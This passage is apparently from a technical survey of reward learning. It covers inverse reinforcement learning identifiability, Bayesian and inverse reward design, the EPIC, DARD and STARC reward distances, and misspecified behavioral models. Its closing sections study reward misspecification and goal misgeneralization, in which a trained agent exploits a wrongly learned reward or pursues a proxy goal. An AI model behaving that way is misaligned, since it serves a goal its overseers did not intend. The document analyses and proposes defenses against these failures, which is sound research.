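where g is the learned reward and h is a potential. The potential gives the classifier somewhere to put information about future value, so that this information doesn't have to end up in the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have certain effects, then at the end of ideal training g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant. Without the restriction on g, the classifier instead learns how good each action is compared with the demonstrator's usual behavior in the training environment, and that can change when the environment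 does.

Fu and colleagues also require the environment to connect its states in a particular way. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states. Suppose instead that every step from a day state leads to a night state and the reverse. Adding 1 to the reward of all day states and subtracting 1/γ from that of all night states then changes no decision. In a new environment where the agent can stay in the daytime, the same adjustment may change its decisions a great deal.

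Cao and colleagues found this condition imprecise because it can hold in an environment with only one action, where the demonstrator has no choices to make. In their version, the links must come from the agent's choices. When the effects of actions are deterministic, a state-only reward can be determined up to a constant if and only if such links connect all the states. When the effects are random, there must also be enough different actions.

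AIRL did transfer in simulations. In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a reward on a four-legged robot running forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl, and scored 130. An agent trained on the true reward scored 316, and a policy copied from the original robot by another method scored −59. But on a running task where the environment stayed the same, restricting the reward to states cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892, as one would expect if the true reward depended partly on actions.

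Demonstrations can sometimes refute the state-only assumption. In the two-state example, each action leads to the same state whether the agent takes it from A or B, so a state-only reward implies the same choice probabilities in both states. A demonstrator who goes to B 71 percent of the time from A and 90 percent from B therefore can't have a state-only reward. But equal probabilities don't confirm the assumption, because an agent that receives the same penalty in both states for choosing "go to A" also produces them.

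Without such a restriction, there may be no guarantee at all. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the rewards for reaching them are (1, 1). S′-redistribution allows the learner to infer (101, −99) instead, since the mean is also 1. If the odds in the new environment are 0.1 and 0.9, the true mean is still 1, but the learned mean is

0.1 × 101 − 0.9 × 99 = −79.

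The agent will now not take the action if it can get a reward of 0 by doing nothing. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are enough to lower the learned mean to −1, so the error can matter even when a simulator is only slightly wrong.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen for every action whose transition probabilities change. For any expected rewards one might pick for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them while matching the true one's expected rewards in the old environment. In the example, this means finding two rewards that have one given mean under the old odds and another under the new odds. This gives two equations with two unknowns, which always have a solution because the odds differ. The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including demonstrations from all the kinds of agent discussed so far. It requires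 rewards that depend on the next state, and limiting the size of rewards would reduce the possible damage.

More informative data can also help. If people compare a recording of each outcome, (1, 1) predicts indifference and (101, −99) predicts a unanimous preference. Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity of both whenever each rules out something the other does not. For instance, Q-values rule out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, and the returns of whole trajectories rule out S′-redistribution but not all shaping. Adding another kind of data doesn't always help, though, because unlimited comparisons of full trajectories with known Boltzmann noise already reveal everything about the reward that recorded demonstrations in the same environment could.

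### Keeping a distribution over reward functions

When several candidates remain, the learner doesn't have to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to assign each reward function a probability instead. The learner starts with a prior P(R) and updates it on the demonstrations D with Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

P(D | R) is the probability of the demonstrated choices under R, usually assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The resulting posterior is the learner's belief after seeing the data.

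Suppose the only candidates in the three-state example are (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9), and the learner considers them equally likely. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the demonstrator goes to A 39 percent of the time under the first candidate and 18 percent under the second. Seeing "go to A" once raises the probability of the first from 50 to 69 percent. Seeing "go to B" changes nothing, because it is equally likely under both. The evidence therefore depends only on how many more times the demonstrator chooses A than C. When that difference reaches ten, the evidence favors the first candidate by about 3,300 to 1, enough to overcome most priors.

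But no amount of data can change the relative probability of two candidates that predict the same data. If a learner's prior makes the rewards (0, 1) three times as likely as the fine for arriving in A, its posterior will too, even after a million demonstrations at the same discount factor. A uniform prior, which *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses, doesn't avoid this dependence on the prior, because someone still has to choose which reward functions it covers. Any reward function it leaves out will have zero probability whatever the data.

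In practice, the learner represents the posterior by a random sample of reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler must solve a planning problem to find the Q-values of each reward function it tries. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids much of this planning by sampling Q-values along with the rewards, so it can handle larger problems. The quality of the approximation matters when the learner uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask next. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects demonstrations this way and reports that a faster approximation gave unreliable uncertainty estimates.

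### Treating a written reward as evidence

Doubt about the intended reward is also reasonable when a programmer has written a reward function down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who designs a robot for grass and dirt paths. Her reward function doesn't handle lava sensibly because she never thought of it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the function she wrote as evidence about what she wanted, given the environment she had in mind.

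A reward function here is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The robot works out how it would behave in Alice's training environment with the weights she wrote, and φ is the list of how much of each feature it would encounter there. The model assumes that Alice tends to write weights that produce good behavior in that environment, as judged by the weights she really wants. The posterior is

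P(w | written weights) ∝ exp(β w·φ) P(w) / Z(w),

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for everything she could have written, so w gets credit only if what she wrote does better by its standards than the alternatives would.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior, unless the prior correlates the lava weight with the weight of some other terrain. The robot can't tell whether lava is bad, but it knows not to rely on what Alice wrote about it.

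Maximizing the expected reward would waste this knowledge, because it is equivalent to planning with the average weights. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero and the robot drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample sets of weights from the posterior and have the robot judge each step by the set that rates that step worst. Some of the sampled sets penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

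This kind of caution needs a reference point. Suppose going somewhere is worth 10 more than staying under one candidate and 1 less under another. If staying counts as 0 under both, the worst case for going is −1, so the robot stays. If going counts as 0 under both, the worst case for staying is −10, so the robot goes. The two versions differ only by a constant added to each candidate, an ambiguity that Amin and Singh call superficial. Such a constant doesn't change what the robot does when it follows a single reward function, but it can when the robot compares worst cases across several. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the robot's average behavior in the training environment as the reference point, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

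In the grid-world experiments, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also did well with only 50 noisy measurements of each square and no lava indicator. It did worse when Alice's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. The experiments used simulated designers with a simple pattern of errors, but real designers may make more systematic mistakes.

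The method also depends on the prior giving some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. If the robot describes terrain only by its red, green and blue color values, probably no weighting of the three captures what Alice wants, so the posterior can only spread its probability over wrong reward functions. Even with a good prior, the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key to be using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) went on to explore.

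## Checking a learned reward against human error and new situations

Whatever method produced a reward function, someone has to decide whether to train an agent on it. Researchers can test a method in a simulation where they know the true reward function, but they need a way to measure how close the learned one is to it.

### How far apart two reward functions are

Comparing reward values directly is misleading. In the two-state environment, the rewards (0, 1) and (0, 100) are far apart but lead to the same choices, while (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) are almost identical but lead to opposite choices. Researchers could instead train an agent on the learned reward and score it with the true reward. But this takes a lot of computation, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, and a bad score may come from poor training rather than a bad reward function.

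EPIC, DARD and STARC are three better measures that share a recipe. They convert each reward function to a standard form without potential shaping, divide it by its size to remove differences in scale, and measure the distance between the results. One standard form used in STARC replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value function, under R, of any fixed policy. The terms with V are potential shaping, and they cancel whatever shaping R already contains. Taking the expectation over S′ removes S′-redistribution as well.

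The table in the first section showed three versions of the reward function (0, 1) that look very different. If the fixed policy picks actions at random, all three become −0.45 for "go to A" and 0.45 for "go to B", so the distance between any two of them is 0.

A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, which is a stricter condition than having the same best policy. The three-state candidates (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9) are 0.82 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, because they rank A and C in opposite orders.

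EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, averages over a fixed distribution of states and actions, so it doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities. Without them, it can't account for S′-redistribution, so it treats the two equivalent rewards for the action that fails one time in ten as different. DARD, which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the transition probabilities, but its standard form is still designed to remove only potential shaping. It can also depend on the rewards of steps that never happen.

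The main advantage of STARC is what it guarantees about lost return. Let R₁ be the true reward function, R₂ the learned one, and J₁(π) the expected true return of policy π. Suppose an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance, U is a constant, and the term in parentheses is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. Skalse and colleagues also proved a bound in the other direction: some switch that R₂ approves of loses at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of at most 10 percent.

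| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes | Potential shaping | Potential shaping | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Needs the environment's transitions | No | Yes | Yes, but samples are enough |
| Upper bound on lost return | Yes, relative to the size of the rewards | None proved | Yes, relative to the range of achievable returns |
| Lower bound on the worst loss | No | Not in every environment | Yes |

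The EPIC bound can be nearly useless when the rewards are large but mostly cancel, as shaping terms do. In practice, the measures differ less than the theory might suggest. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between measured distance and the regret of following the learned reward's best policy was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC.

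Estimating the distance from samples in larger environments is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one, so the estimates ranked the candidates correctly but exaggerated the distances.

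Outside a simulation, nobody has the true reward function to compare a learned one with. Researchers can compare two learned reward functions with each other, but agreement is little evidence that either is correct if both rest on the same wrong assumption about people.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's behavior alone isn't enough to learn both their reward function and a behavioral model that accounts for their systematic mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits the behavior if p(R) is the observed policy.

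Every reward function fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs. For someone who always goes to B in the two-state environment, they are:

- An indifferent planner, which goes to B whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. This person wants nothing.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for "go to B" and 0 for "go to A". This person wants exactly what they do.
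- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for "go to B" and 0 for "go to A". This person gets it wrong every time.

A machine built to help this person would take them to B under the greedy interpretation and keep them away from B under the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

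Amin and Singh could learn more about the reward by changing the environment because they assumed the demonstrator was optimal. Without an assumption like this, new environments may not help. If a planner p and a reward R explain what a person does, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. The two minus signs cancel in every environment, so watching the person in new ones can't distinguish the two explanations.

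Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy, so the program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs need programs only slightly longer than that, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its negative.

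A sensible planner-reward pair is probably more complex, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy also doesn't determine which choices count as mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

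The simplicity result is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The degenerate pairs are provably close to the minimum length in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding a maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments for the conjecture that sensible pairs are further from the minimum.

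One reply to the problem is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observations alone can't establish. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Suppose Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and either could explain her call. Seeing how Alice reached her decision might show which one she has, but only to someone who already knows what the steps in her thinking refer to.

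A version of the sign problem also appears when a learner has to work out which raters to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater k their own β in the Boltzmann model of comparisons, written αₖ. This value is positive for a reliable rater, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse recording. Flipping the signs of every reward and every αₖ together changes none of the probabilities. The learner starts with a reward of zero and trusts all raters equally, so its first steps follow the majority.

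This method found the right sign in all 200 synthetic runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, but the wrong sign in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. The belief that most raters are reliable serves as a normative assumption here, and the comparisons can't confirm it.

### How wrong the behavioral model can be

A learner has to assume some model of behavior, and no simple model describes people exactly, so it matters how much error each model tolerates. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) determines, for the three standard models, when a learner with the wrong model is still certain to find a reward function with the right optimal policies or the right ranking of all policies.

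| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the learned rewards. The Boltzmann model also identifies the best action when someone makes mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of how serious they are, although its estimate of how much they matter will be wrong. It fails for someone who wants to quit smoking but usually smokes anyway, because it treats the most frequent action as the best one.

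A wrong discount factor causes more trouble. Suppose the demonstrator always goes to B and the learner assumes γ = 0.89, when the real value is 0.9. The behavior fits rewards of 0 for staying in A, 890 for going from A to B, −999 for going back and −109 for staying in B. With γ = 0.89, staying in B forever gives a discounted return of −991, which is better than the −999 from going back to A and staying there. With γ = 0.9, staying in B gives −1,090. An agent that uses the correct discount factor with these rewards therefore leaves B at once and never returns.

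These rewards are (0, 1) plus potential shaping for a discount factor of 0.89, with Φ(B) = 1,000. At 0.9 the shaping terms no longer cancel, leaving in effect a penalty of 10 for each arrival in B. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor produces the same penalty. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if potential shaping doesn't change a behavioral model's output, no error in the discount factor, however small, guarantees a STARC distance below 0.5. This applies to all three standard models in any environment where actions affect state transitions.

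They proved the same for errors in the transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. The rewards (101, −99) in the previous section show how this happens. These results are serious for anyone who wants to learn human preferences, because published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, and there is good evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor.

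However, the theorems only rule out a guarantee; they don't predict what a typical learner will do. A learner that prefers small rewards is unlikely to choose 890 and −999 when (0, 1) also fits. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true one is still included. Skalse also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioral model led to large errors in the learned reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

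Another of their theorems states that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the reward, for any behavioral model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward. For example, with β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes to B 50.02 percent of the time when the rewards are (0, 0.001) and 49.98 percent of the time when they are (0.001, 0), so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. But as Skalse points out, the proof only uses reward functions very close to zero, and a learner can exclude those by setting a minimum size.

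### Optimizing a reward where it is wrong

Reward misspecification means training an agent on a reward function that differs from the intended one in a way that changes behavior. It can happen when people write rewards by hand, as with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. When rewards are learned, partial identifiability can also cause it, because the learner may pick a reward function that fits all the data but is wrong in situations the data doesn't cover.

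Suppose a learner assigns the correct rewards, 0 and 1, to states A and B, but assigns 5 to state C, whose true reward is 0. Nobody visited C in the recordings, so the learned reward function makes no errors on test data from the same source. But an agent trained on it goes straight to C and stays there. Skalse and colleagues give this as the reason not to rely on a test set, since it shows how accurate the reward is on the data, while optimization takes the agent away from the data.

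More data of the same kind may not help if none of it covers the new situation. Inverse reward design is meant for such cases. Wrong answers from raters who see only part of what happened make the problem worse, because the learned reward can then be wrong even where there is plenty of data.

How much such an error matters depends on what we compare it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theorists usually compare an agent with the best possible policy, even though an agent that falls short of it may still do a lot of good. They note that some theorists also compare agents with the worst possible policy, and cite Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) as an example. But a malicious agent would choose that policy, whereas the usual worry about misspecified rewards is that an agent does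 harm as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The STARC bound measures loss relative to the range between the best and worst policies' returns. Suppose the best policy has a return of 100, the worst has −1,000, and the world without the agent would be worth 90. A loss of only 5 percent of the range is 55, which leaves a return of 45, half of what people would have had without the agent.

Marklund and colleagues therefore propose that an agent is harmful if it leaves the world worth less than it would have been without the agent, and helpful if it leaves the world worth more. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from catastrophe, they add a second reference value, roughly what the world would be worth if its state had nothing to do with human preferences. The closer an agent brings the world's value to this second value, the more of the benefits of past human activity it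 has undone.

### Goals that training rarely separates

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its training reward is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to look for cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

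The difficulty resembles partial identifiability, with the agent in place of the reward learner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a reward function that leads to nearly the same behavior in training as the true one. If the cheese is always in the corner, training favors neither goal, and even if it is occasionally elsewhere, training may favor the true goal too weakly to change what the agent learns.

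Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this precise. They call each possible layout of the maze a level. A level separates the two goals if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy on every level.

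Suppose, for example, that ε = 0.02 and 1 percent of training levels separate the goals. Even if the proxy-seeking mouse gets no reward in those levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within ε. If 95 percent of levels separate the goals after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each by ignoring the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.76. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce this mouse. That depends on which passing policies the training method tends to find.

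One remedy is to replace the fixed distribution of levels with minimax-regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to minimize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. An adversary that looked for low return could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach, and the mouse would learn nothing because every policy gets nothing there. Regret in those mazes is zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret avoids them.

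If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε has a regret of at most ε for every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. With ε = 0.02, the mouse now loses at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.76. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound gets worse in proportion to its shortfall.

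In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones did better. But they didn't always find a minimax-regret policy, and some agents they trained still pursued the proxy goal.

The remedy doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but the adversary must be able to create levels where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behavior, for instance in a simulator. If every level available before deployment puts the cheese in the corner, the adversary can't find such a level. The agent might then have to recognize an unfamiliar situation after deployment and ask an expert, which Trinh and colleagues have studied.

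The training reward must also be correct in the separating levels. This is hard to ensure because these levels are unusual cases that the designer may not have considered and the data may barely cover. Suppose the mouse's reward function was learned from demonstrations in which the cheese was always in the corner. It may then reward reaching the corner instead of reaching the cheese. Under that reward, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has zero regret, and the adversary will train it to reach the corner in every maze.
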